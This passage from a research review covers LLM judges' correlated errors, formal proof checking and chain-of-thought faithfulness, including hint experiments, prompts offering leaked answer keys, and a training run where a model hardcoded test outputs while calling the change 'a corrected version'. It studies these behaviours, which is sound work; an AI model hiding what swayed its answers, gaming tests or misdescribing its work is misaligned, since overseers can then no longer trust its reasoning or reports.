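independent judges. In the middle column, φ is 0.44. However many judges we add, the result never exceeds 1/φ. The number is easy to over-interpret. It describes how precisely the panel's average verdict is known and, as the table shows, a panel worth 1.6 judges can still get most of the benefit of voting.

Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between the models was 0.39, so the nine gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The panel agreed with the majority of the human labels 72.0% of the time, and the best single model did so 71.8% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. On a second set of sentence pairs, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 points. That comparison slightly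 overstates the single model's advantage, because the best model was different on each set and a user wouldn't know in advance which one to pick.

Newer, more accurate judges seem to share even more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often, about 92% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone.

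Some of those shared mistakes may be errors in the benchmark. If a label is wrong, all the judges that get the item right are marked wrong together. When judges disagree with only 8% of the labels, a few bad labels could account for much of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that bad labels had little effect, but they reported that check for the ten weaker judges, which make enough errors of their own to hide it.

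#### Does another model family help?

The evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different developers makes their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or underlying architecture, and also when they are more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found little benefit from changing developer among frontier judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Errors were less correlated when strong and weak models were mixed, with a correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open one. But this independence helps little if the weaker models make too many errors. A majority vote of six frontier models and five small ones was right 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the best three.

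The evidence is stronger for choosing a judge from a different family than the *generator*. Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from their own family. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about medical images. Every judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had produced itself, even after the analysis accounted for each judge's leniency and how convincing each generator's mistakes were. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) also detected errors better by using a model of the same size from a different series, though it used classifiers applied to the model's internal activations rather than a judge that reads the text.

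A second call to the same model can help if it differs from the first. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists ways a judge can find errors that the same model made as the generator. The judge can compare several attempts and investigate where they disagree, concentrate on one claim, or look up a source the generator never consulted. This fits the results on proofs, where specialized prompts helped a small model more than repeating one prompt did.

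### Machine-checked proofs

All these aids still depend on a language model's judgment. A mathematician or a model can avoid this dependence by writing the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and results already proved. The program rejects a proof with a missing step, whereas a language-model judge can overlook the gap.

The program can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0 unless the translator chooses a number type with negatives. A careless translation of the baker's problem could therefore yield a verified proof that a baker who has 72 rolls and sells 80 is left with none. A translation can also include assumptions that contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the program would then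 accept a proof of anything.

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original. This is usually less work than checking the proof, because the statement is much shorter, but it requires a person or a judge who understands both versions. Formal verification also applies only to the formal proof, so it doesn't catch errors in an informal chain of thought that the model wrote first.

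Tests of computer programs have a similar weakness, and the size of that problem is partly known. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a program is correct. Language models did most of the reviewing and flagged 646 tasks. Often the description allowed two readings, and some tests would pass a trivial program. One description asked for a series of dates including both the first day and the last. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test required nine, so programs that followed the description failed. These figures don't show how often formal statements of theorems are wrong.

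### Which aid suits which problem?

For benchmarks and for training on problems with known solutions, a reference that a person has confirmed is the most worthwhile help, because the hour of expert work can be reused for every later verdict on that problem. Critics have an unusual advantage in programming because, if they name an input on which the program fails, someone can run it to check whether the fault is real or invented. New mathematics has no reference, so formal proof is the most reliable option where someone can translate the problem into a formal language. Otherwise, a critic or a set of specialized prompts is more promising than a large panel of similar judges.

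Many subjects have no single correct solution and no formal language for writing out the reasoning. In these subjects, an evaluator can break the judgment into written criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 cases in which a judge had to decide whether a research report, or the record of a coding session, met one criterion. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 had 89.4% on the coding sessions. Human annotators scored about the same against the final labels (94.5% and 90.5%).

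These high scores apply to criteria that people can settle by looking at the evidence. Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for a subjective preference or depended on missing information. Someone must also choose the criteria, and a report can meet all of them and still contain bad arguments that none of them cover.

Legal judgments are harder to break into parts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, a 2025 study, compared a language model's grades with those of human examiners on a Polish legal exam, which candidates take to join the body that hears appeals over public contracts. The grades differed substantially. The researchers concluded that deciding a case requires interpretation, which takes more than generating text.

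Agreement among judges is also harder to interpret in such subjects. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that both tended to make the same errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could disagreement among the people who supplied the labels, and the data were not enough to separate the two explanations. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will help in these subjects by turning a vague judgment into small objections that a judge can check. So far they have tested it only on tasks where a program can determine the right answer.

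## Do models say what swayed their answers?

A reference solution or a formal proof can show that a model's working is valid, but not that the model reached its answer that way. To test that, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint. If the answer changes, the hint probably influenced the model, and they can check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

### How the hint experiment works

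Suppose the baker's problem is multiple choice, with the options (A) 42, (B) 52, (C) 62 and (D) 72. A researcher asks the question, and the model picks B. The researcher then asks again in a new conversation, adding the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", and the model picks C.

The second chain of thought might read "6 × 12 = 72. The baker sells 10 rolls, and 72 − 10 = 62." It never mentions the professor, so the researcher records that the model didn't acknowledge the hint. A chain of thought that did acknowledge it might read "I get 52, but the professor is probably right, so C."

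The researcher repeats this with many questions and keeps only the cases where the answer changed to the hinted option. If 40 of 100 answers changed, and 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the hint's influence, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The other 60 don't count because nothing shows that the hint determined the answer. Most papers call this rate "faithfulness", but critics dispute that it measures that, so *acknowledgement rate* is the safer name.

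An answer can also change by chance. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark twice, with no hint either time. It got 52 wrong on the first attempt and 16 of those right on the second. If the second prompt had contained a hint towards the right answer, researchers would have attributed all 16 changes to the hint and faulted the model for not mentioning it.

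### From GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, describe two of its hints: a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always A, and a suggested answer. The models followed these hints and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention them.

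Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than older models do. When a hint about a Stanford professor changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, the chain of thought described the hint's influence 59% of the time.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their acknowledgement rates as 25% for Claude and 39% for R1, apparently over all six kinds. Later accounts of the 39% vary, and one passage in Young's paper gives it for both models, which contradicts the abstract. The 39% also isn't comparable with the 59% for R1, which covers only the professor hint.

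Chen and colleagues adjusted their rates to account for guessing, assuming that a model guesses evenly among the options. METR points out that a model may first rule out one or two options, and would then pick the hinted one by chance more often than the adjustment allows for.

### Twelve open models

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), most of them released in 2025 or early 2026. Each model answered 498 exam and science questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Five of them added text to the prompt:

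- a Stanford professor's opinion
- a claim that the model itself had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- a note about which answer the automatic grader expects
- an answer obtained through unauthorized access to the answer key

The sixth hint only reordered the options, so there was no text to mention, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five moved 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint, since a passing mention didn't count. The table shows the percentage that did:

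| Model | Professor | Earlier answer | Metadata | Grader | Unauthorized access | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 67.1 | 37.0 | 76.8 | 94.0 | 98.1 | 89.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.6 | 16.7 | 85.0 | 96.0 | 82.3 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 78.4 | 42.0 | 75.7 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 81.0 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 48.0 | 13.9 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 96.9 | 75.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.1 | 31.0 | 70.9 | 81.3 | 87.8 | 74.8 |
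| MiniMax-M2.5 | 68.2 | 34.8 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 51.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.2 | 55.6 | 88.6 | 96.4 | 82.7 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.5 | 29.9 | 76.2 | 68.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.4 | 58.1 | 74.8 | 59.0 | 58.6 | 60.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57.5 | 25.0 | 59.3 | 62.5 | 63.7 | 56.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 64.9 | 35.2 | 56.5 | 53.7 | 59.2 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 53.2 | 32.5 | 26.7 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 39.7 |
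| All models | 53.9 | 35.5 | 69.9 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 69.7 |

The last column depends partly on which hints a model followed. A model that mostly followed the grader and unauthorized-access hints gets a high overall rate, because models tend to mention those hints in their chains of thought. If all five hints count equally, the range across models shrinks from 50 points to 35, and gpt-oss-120b drops from second place to fifth. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale stays first and Seed-1.6-Flash last.

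Model size explains little of the variation. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and QwQ-32B are the same size, but their overall rates differ by 25 points. Young concludes that training matters more than size. This is plausible, but comparing twelve models that differ in many ways can't isolate the effect of training. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model did better than the older one, however the hints are weighted.

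Chance may account for part of the low acknowledgment rate for the "earlier answer" hint, since Young did not adjust for answers that would have moved to the hinted option anyway. By Young's counts, this hint moved only about 11% of answers, while the unauthorized-access hint moved 54%. If 3% of answers would have moved without the hint, more than a quarter of the "earlier answer" cases would involve no influence to acknowledge, compared with about one in eighteen of the unauthorized-access cases.

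The wording of a hint also affects how often models acknowledge it. Cornish and Rogers report that Chen and colleagues found *lower* acknowledgment rates for hints from an illicit source, whereas Young found the highest rates for such hints. Young's unauthorized-access hint told the model to use the information, while the version Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR reproduces, let the model decide. A model told to do something is more likely to write about doing it. R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one, and Young gives more explicit hints, possible updates to R1 and different scoring as reasons for the difference. On Young's data, a second scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

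Young also searched for telltale words such as "professor" in the chain of thought and the final answer separately. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young describes the difference as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and the system prompt asked only for a single letter. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of the acknowledgements.

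### When the hint is right

Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles about the order of objects, such as birds on a branch. Their strong hint was a "dev note" stating that the correct answer was A. The note was false for 299 puzzles and true for 146. R1 mentioned it in 94.6% of the puzzles where it was false and in 1.4% (two puzzles) of those where it was true. A weaker hint, in which the user suggested A and asked for the model's opinion, produced a smaller gap, 29.8% against 4%.

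Acknowledgement rates usually count only the answers that a hint changed, but Cornish and Rogers counted every puzzle in these percentages. R1 had solved all but one of the puzzles without a hint, so a correct note could change almost no answers. A false note contradicts R1's working, which gives R1 a reason to mention it. In one puzzle, R1 worked out that the answer was B, mentioned that the developer note gave A, and answered A with a caveat. The false note moved 31 correct answers to A, and R1 mentioned it in 30 of them. Counting only those answers, its acknowledgement rate would be 97%, though the sample is very small.

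The correct note still changed how R1 reasoned, even where it didn't change the answer. Without a hint, R1 rechecked its work or looked for an alternative solution in 62% of the puzzles whose answer was A. With the correct note, it did so in 45%, although it almost never mentioned the note. With a false note, it rechecked in nearly every case. An experiment that keeps only changed answers would miss the correct note's effect on reasoning.

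### Contradictions without a planted hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unstated influences that nobody had planted. They asked questions in reversed pairs, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no.

In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the published example it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, but the model can't have applied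 the same standard to both questions.

Across 4,834 pairs, with ten answers to each question, Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on similar questions generally.
- The question it did worse on was one where that leaning gives the wrong answer.

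The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. With a larger budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave contradictory answers slightly more often, because it made up reasons on some questions that it had declined to answer with the smaller one.

R1's 0.37% doesn't conflict with the 39% of hints it acknowledged. The hint experiment counts only answers known to have been swayed, while this one counts all pairs, and the model may have got most of those right. A consistent pair of answers also doesn't show that either explanation is faithful.

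Arcuschin and colleagues think the contradictions arise because a model often leans towards an answer first and then produces reasoning to support it. They acknowledge that changing the order of the names may instead change which facts the model recalls. In that case, the reasoning might reflect what the model did each time, even though the two results conflict. They consider this less likely because the contradictions are systematic, but they have not ruled it out.

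### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments don't distinguish unfaithful reasoning from incomplete reasoning. A transformer combines many influences at once, so any readable account has to leave some out. A model might use a hint without mentioning it, just as it leaves out most of what it knows about the question.

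If that is all that happens, they argue, the hint should turn up when the model explains itself repeatedly. They had small models answer each question 128 times and kept the answers that moved to the hinted option. If c of n such chains of thought mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's opinion as the hint, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B, while two Llama models stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata or in marks beside the options, extra attempts made little difference for these models.

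This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint at all. A model that mentioned it at random in 13.4% of attempts would also reach 90% in 16 attempts (1 − 0.866¹⁶). Zaman and Srivastava concede that the measure can't separate the two explanations in individual cases, but they argue that the difference between hint types supports their explanation. That difference could equally mean that models mention professors more readily than metadata.

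Their scoring also raises doubt. Only 36% of the hint mentions their judge reported were correct, and the chance of at least one false report grows over 16 attempts. They got the same findings when they repeated some of their other tests on texts without hint words, but they don't report doing this for repeated sampling. In their abstract, they also attribute much of the omission to tight token limits, but they tested this by drawing more answers, not longer ones. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

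Even if the objection is right about the model's computation, it should not much reassure someone monitoring a deployed system. That person usually sees one chain of thought per answer, so they need to know how often a single chain of thought mentions the influence.

#### Omission and false statement

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still include steps that the model used. Zaman and Srivastava tested this by moving chains of thought between prompts. For the baker's problem, they would take the working that the model wrote after seeing the professor's opinion ("72 − 10 = 62") and place it after the original question, which doesn't mention the professor. If the model then gives 62 a higher probability than it did with its original working, the written steps must carry some of the hint's influence.

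With the professor hint, transplanted chains of thought made all three small models more likely to give the hinted answer on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. Results were less consistent in larger models. When the hint was in metadata, for instance, the transplanted chains made Qwen3-32B less likely to give the hinted answer. Other tests that alter or remove the chain of thought also classed many of the same chains as faithful.

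These results are evidence that the written steps help produce the answer, but they don't show that the steps reveal what swayed the model. "The baker sells 10 rolls" gives no sign that the model replaced 20 with 10 because of the professor's opinion.

Leaving out the hint does less harm when the hint is wrong, because working that leads to a wrong answer such as 62 must contain a mistake or a gap, which a judge who checks validity may find. If the hint is right, every step can be valid, and a reader can't tell from the working that the hint was left out. Most of these experiments use wrong hints because their influence is easier to detect, so they mostly study cases where a reader has another way to notice the problem.

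### Hints too complicated to use silently

A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything, so there is no strong reason to expect its chain of thought to mention the hint. METR tested whether models are more likely to mention a hint that takes several steps to use. In one of its 131 clues, a note attached to a code change gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002. The line has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, which most models can't work out without intermediate steps.

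The questions were hard mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical. METR kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts without a clue. If the model then solved one with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B.

METR scored the chains of thought by two standards. The strict standard required the text to acknowledge the clue, and the models often failed it even when the clue was complex. The relaxed standard also accepted a text that showed every major step in working out the clue. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and it suspects these may be labelling errors.

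Under the relaxed standard, a chain of thought can pass even if the model lies about where its calculation came from. In an example invented by METR, the clue reads "7 + 8 * 2". The model claims that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 to the result and answers 23. This passes because the text includes all the arithmetic. A reader can see what calculation the model did, but has to infer from the strange story about a dream whether the model cheated.

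An evaluator can sometimes infer from the chain of thought that a model used a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the clues were simple enough to use without written reasoning. A model that can't solve an olympiad-level problem apparently has trouble writing a convincing solution to one.

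The test made detection easier in some ways. The runs with clues used problems that the model couldn't solve, while those without clues used problems that it sometimes could, so o3 may have picked up on that difference as well. METR also had to prompt the models forcefully to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The forceful prompting may have made the models write about the clues more than they otherwise would. Expert prompters tried and failed to get the models to hide their use of complex clues, but METR notes that training might work.

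### What a low acknowledgement rate proves

If models rarely mention an influence that changed their answers, and chance changes have been ruled out, this shows that the chain of thought leaves out some things that decided the answer. A reader therefore can't treat the lack of any mention of an influence as evidence that it was absent. A low rate of mention doesn't show that the written steps played no part in producing the answer, or that a model could carry out a complicated plan without writing about it.

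How often a model acknowledges the hints that sway it also depends on the test. In four studies with different hints, questions and scoring, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%, 59%, 75% and 97% of the hints that swayed its answers. METR also found that small changes in how a prompt presented the same clue could change Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate considerably. A single rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would acknowledge an untested influence.

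Low rates of mentioning an influence matter most when the influence is as easy to use as a professor's opinion. METR gives the example of a model that considers an applicant's membership of a protected group when reviewing a résumé. The model can do this without writing out any steps, and it can nearly always find something else in the résumé to cite as the reason.

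## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A chain of thought can leave out a hint and still help produce the answer. Researchers test for this by changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

A model can draw on both the prompt and its chain of thought when it gives its final answer. It can use the prompt to write the steps and then use the steps to get the answer, or it can get the answer directly from the prompt. It can also do both at once. In the baker's problem, a model that uses its steps subtracts 20 from the 72 it has written, while one that bypasses them might work out 52 internally or copy a professor's suggestion.

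Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, list three properties that a faithful chain needs. P stands for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer. H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once we know the chain, is low. "72 − 20 = 52" is sufficient, while "I'll multiply and then subtract" is not.
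- **Completeness:** once we know the chain, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. This fails if the model writes "72 − 20 = 52" and then picks 62 because the professor did.
- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer. Only an experiment can show this.

The three aren't quite logically independent, though Jia and colleagues say they are. A perfectly sufficient chain leaves no uncertainty about the answer for the prompt to reduce, so it is always complete.

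A chain can also have all three properties and still leave out something that influenced the answer. If the professor's hint leads the model to write "72 − 10 = 62" and the model uses that line to answer 62, the chain has all three properties but doesn't mention the professor.

### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing a chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four tests that researchers still use. They ran the tests on an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences.

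| Change to the chain | What they measured | If it changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short and ask for the answer | The answer | The missing steps mattered | The answer was settled before the cut |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer | The model probably used the altered step | The model ignored the mistake or repaired it |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy | A drop suggests that the exact wording carried hidden information | The exact wording mattered little |
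| Replace it with rows of dots | Accuracy compared with no chain | A gain suggests that the model computes something useful while the dots go by | Extra tokens alone don't help |

In one question, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of people own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its chain of thought, the model continued from the altered step and got 6%. That wasn't one of the answer options, and the model picked 4.67%.

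The table below shows results for five of the eight sets. The last two columns give roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the points where the researchers cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
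| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended on its chain most for algebra, where it did badly without one, and hardly at all for easy science questions. Depending on the chain did not always make the model more accurate. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, and on HellaSwag it reduced accuracy.

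The last column may overstate the effect of the inserted mistakes. After each one, the model regenerated the rest of the chain, which can change the answer even without a mistake.

Rewording the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, and replacing it with dots didn't improve accuracy over answering without a chain. Lanham and colleagues concluded that neither codes hidden in the wording nor extra computing time explained the benefit of a chain.

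### Do larger models depend on their chains less?

Lanham and colleagues also measured how often writing a chain first changed the answer in models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six, it changed its answer more often than any other model, larger or smaller. On addition problems, answers changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. The researchers inferred that a model writes faithful chains only if it is capable enough to use them but not so capable that it can do without them.

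Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, states that Lanham and colleagues found larger models generally more faithful, but they found the opposite. Their result is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from one family of models that predates today's reasoning models.

The share of answers that stay the same without the chain is also a flawed measure of faithfulness, because a weak model that always picks option A will give the same answer either way. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) found a similar trend with model size in some open models. It then corrected for this letter bias by dividing the share of unchanged answers by how often the model picked the same letter after the options were shuffled.

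After this correction, small models no longer looked especially unfaithful, and the unfaithfulness score closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear relation). The researchers took this as a reason to doubt the measure. But part of the relation seems built into the correction. With four options, a model that is always right will pick the same letter after a shuffle only about a quarter of the time, and dividing by that rate roughly quadruples its score.

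A newer experiment found the opposite trend on a task that models can't do without writing. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, had 25 open models and training checkpoints track four letters through swaps between numbered boxes, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin then replaced one arrangement with a different, equally possible one and had the model continue. Because the task is exact, the altered line has only one correct continuation.

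The smallest Qwen3 models followed the change in 16 to 18% of cases, and those with 14 billion parameters in 97 to nearly 100%. Part of the increase comes from weak models being bad at tracking swaps. But among the more capable models, the trend remained when Xin counted only problems where the model's own steps had been right. Without written steps, these models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

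The two trends are compatible because a larger model can answer more easy questions without a chain, but also follows the chain more accurately when it needs one. Xin's prompts included worked examples that recorded every arrangement, which may have encouraged the models to rely on the text. The largest models had 14 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models ran with their long reasoning mode switched off, so we can't assume that frontier reasoning models behave the same way.

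### Measuring the two routes directly

Jia and colleagues wanted measures that work on any task. To measure sufficiency, they show an outside model the chain and measure the model's uncertainty about the answer. They have two methods for completeness and necessity.

The first method is masking, which stops the model from looking at part of the text while it produces the answer. If hiding the prompt changes the probabilities of the possible answers, the chain was incomplete. If hiding the chain changes them, the chain was necessary. The second method uses gradients to estimate how much a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer. The researchers add up these sensitivities for the prompt and for the chain, then divide each sum by the total.

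Both methods have limitations. Even when the prompt is hidden from the answer, the model's internal representation of each chain token still draws on the prompt, so information could reach the answer through those representations without appearing in the words. The gradient shares are sums over tokens, so a longer chain may get a larger share merely because it has more tokens.

To check the measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four frontier models judged that Qwen's chains acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek's 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. The masking measure of necessity ranked DeepSeek higher, and the researchers concluded that this measure was unreliable.

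That conclusion doesn't follow, because a chain can include an admission that the model used a hint even if the model didn't need the chain to reach its answer. Qwen may have depended less on its chain, as the masking measure indicated. Also, with only two models, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

### Training a model to go through its chain

Jia and colleagues then tried to make models more faithful during reinforcement learning. They left the rewards alone and changed how the model learned from its attempts, in four ways:

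- *Update mask* hides the prompt from the answer while the model is learning.
- *Gradient mask* leaves the prompt visible but stops training from directly strengthening the link between the prompt and the answer.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the tokens of the chain contribute directly to the changes in the model's parameters.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that shortcuts from the prompt become less dependable.

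In the first experiment, a small Gemma 3 model did arithmetic problems with prompts that included a professor's guess, and the guess was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four methods increased how often the model was counted as mentioning the guess, and CoT Gradient also improved accuracy when the guess was wrong. But any chain of thought that contained the guessed number counted as a mention, so when the guess was right, a correct calculation would count too.

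The researchers also changed the guessed number, separately in the prompt and in the chain, and compared the effects on the answer. With ordinary training, the copy in the prompt mattered more as training went on. With every method except FACT, whose results were less consistent, the copy in the chain mattered about as much as the copy in the prompt, or more.

In the second experiment, larger Gemma 3 models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by listing the expected output for each test. The 4-billion-parameter model's programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, whichever method the researchers used. The chain of thought almost never showed the cheating after ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it showed the cheating much more often with the other three methods.

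The chains didn't necessarily disclose the trick, though. In the published examples, they describe the list of test answers as "a corrected version" of the program. A reader who trusted that description might miss the trick, but examining the code would reveal it.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. Models trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as models with ordinary training, and were equally accurate without hints. But ordinary training made models less likely to mention a hint they had followed, while CoT Gradient kept the rate of explicit mentions stable. CoT Gradient therefore seems to make some shortcuts easier to see without removing them. Nobody has yet shown that it works on frontier models.

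### Does sampling more chains help?

Developers often have a model answer a question several times and take the most common answer. Mehta tested whether this also makes the reasoning more faithful, using 100 grade-school math problems and 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem. Mehta scored a chain 1 if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy with 1, 5 and 20 chains | Average score with 1, 5 and 20 chains |
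|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78%, 90%, 86% | 0.54, 0.51, 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78%, 74.3%, 74.3% | 0.27, 0.89, 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98%, 99%, 98% | 0.44, 0.48, 0.54 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 81%, 86%, 83% | 0.26, 0.21, 0.22 |

Mehta concludes that the effect depends on the model, and that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several chains. Overthinking can't be the explanation if the chains are separate attempts, as described in the method, because the number of chains then has no effect on how the model produces each one. Drawing more chains should make the average score more precise without raising or lowering it.

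The jump from 0.27 to 0.89 therefore probably comes from a fault in the experiment. A score of 74.3% isn't possible on 100 problems, which suggests that some of Claude's results are missing. Also, when the program that extracted answers found no clear answer, it took the last number in the text, and a misread number could count as a change caused by reasoning.

Voting could still favour chains that the model depended on, if those chains led to the same answer more often. Testing this would require comparing the chains that gave the winning answer with those that didn't, but Mehta's averages combine all the chains.

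### What follows if the answer doesn't change?

If we delete a model's working on the baker's problem and it still answers 52, the working wasn't necessary, but it may still describe how the model got the answer. A capable model might multiply 6 by 12 and subtract 20 internally, then write down those same two operations. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, though they see no strong reason to expect it.

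An inserted mistake can also mislead us if the model repairs it. If we change a line to "6 × 12 = 62", the model may correct the error and still answer 52. The unchanged answer would suggest that the model had ignored its chain, even though it had to use the chain to find the mistake. Xin's task makes such repairs difficult because the altered arrangement looks normal, and the model would have to redo every earlier swap to detect the change. No model repaired more than 6% of the altered chains for which Xin reports a repair rate.

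Altered chains are also text that the model would not have written, so its reaction to a broken-off argument or rows of dots may be weak evidence of how it normally works. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, long rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two sets of questions, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain with a single "..." because they consider repeated dots less reliable.

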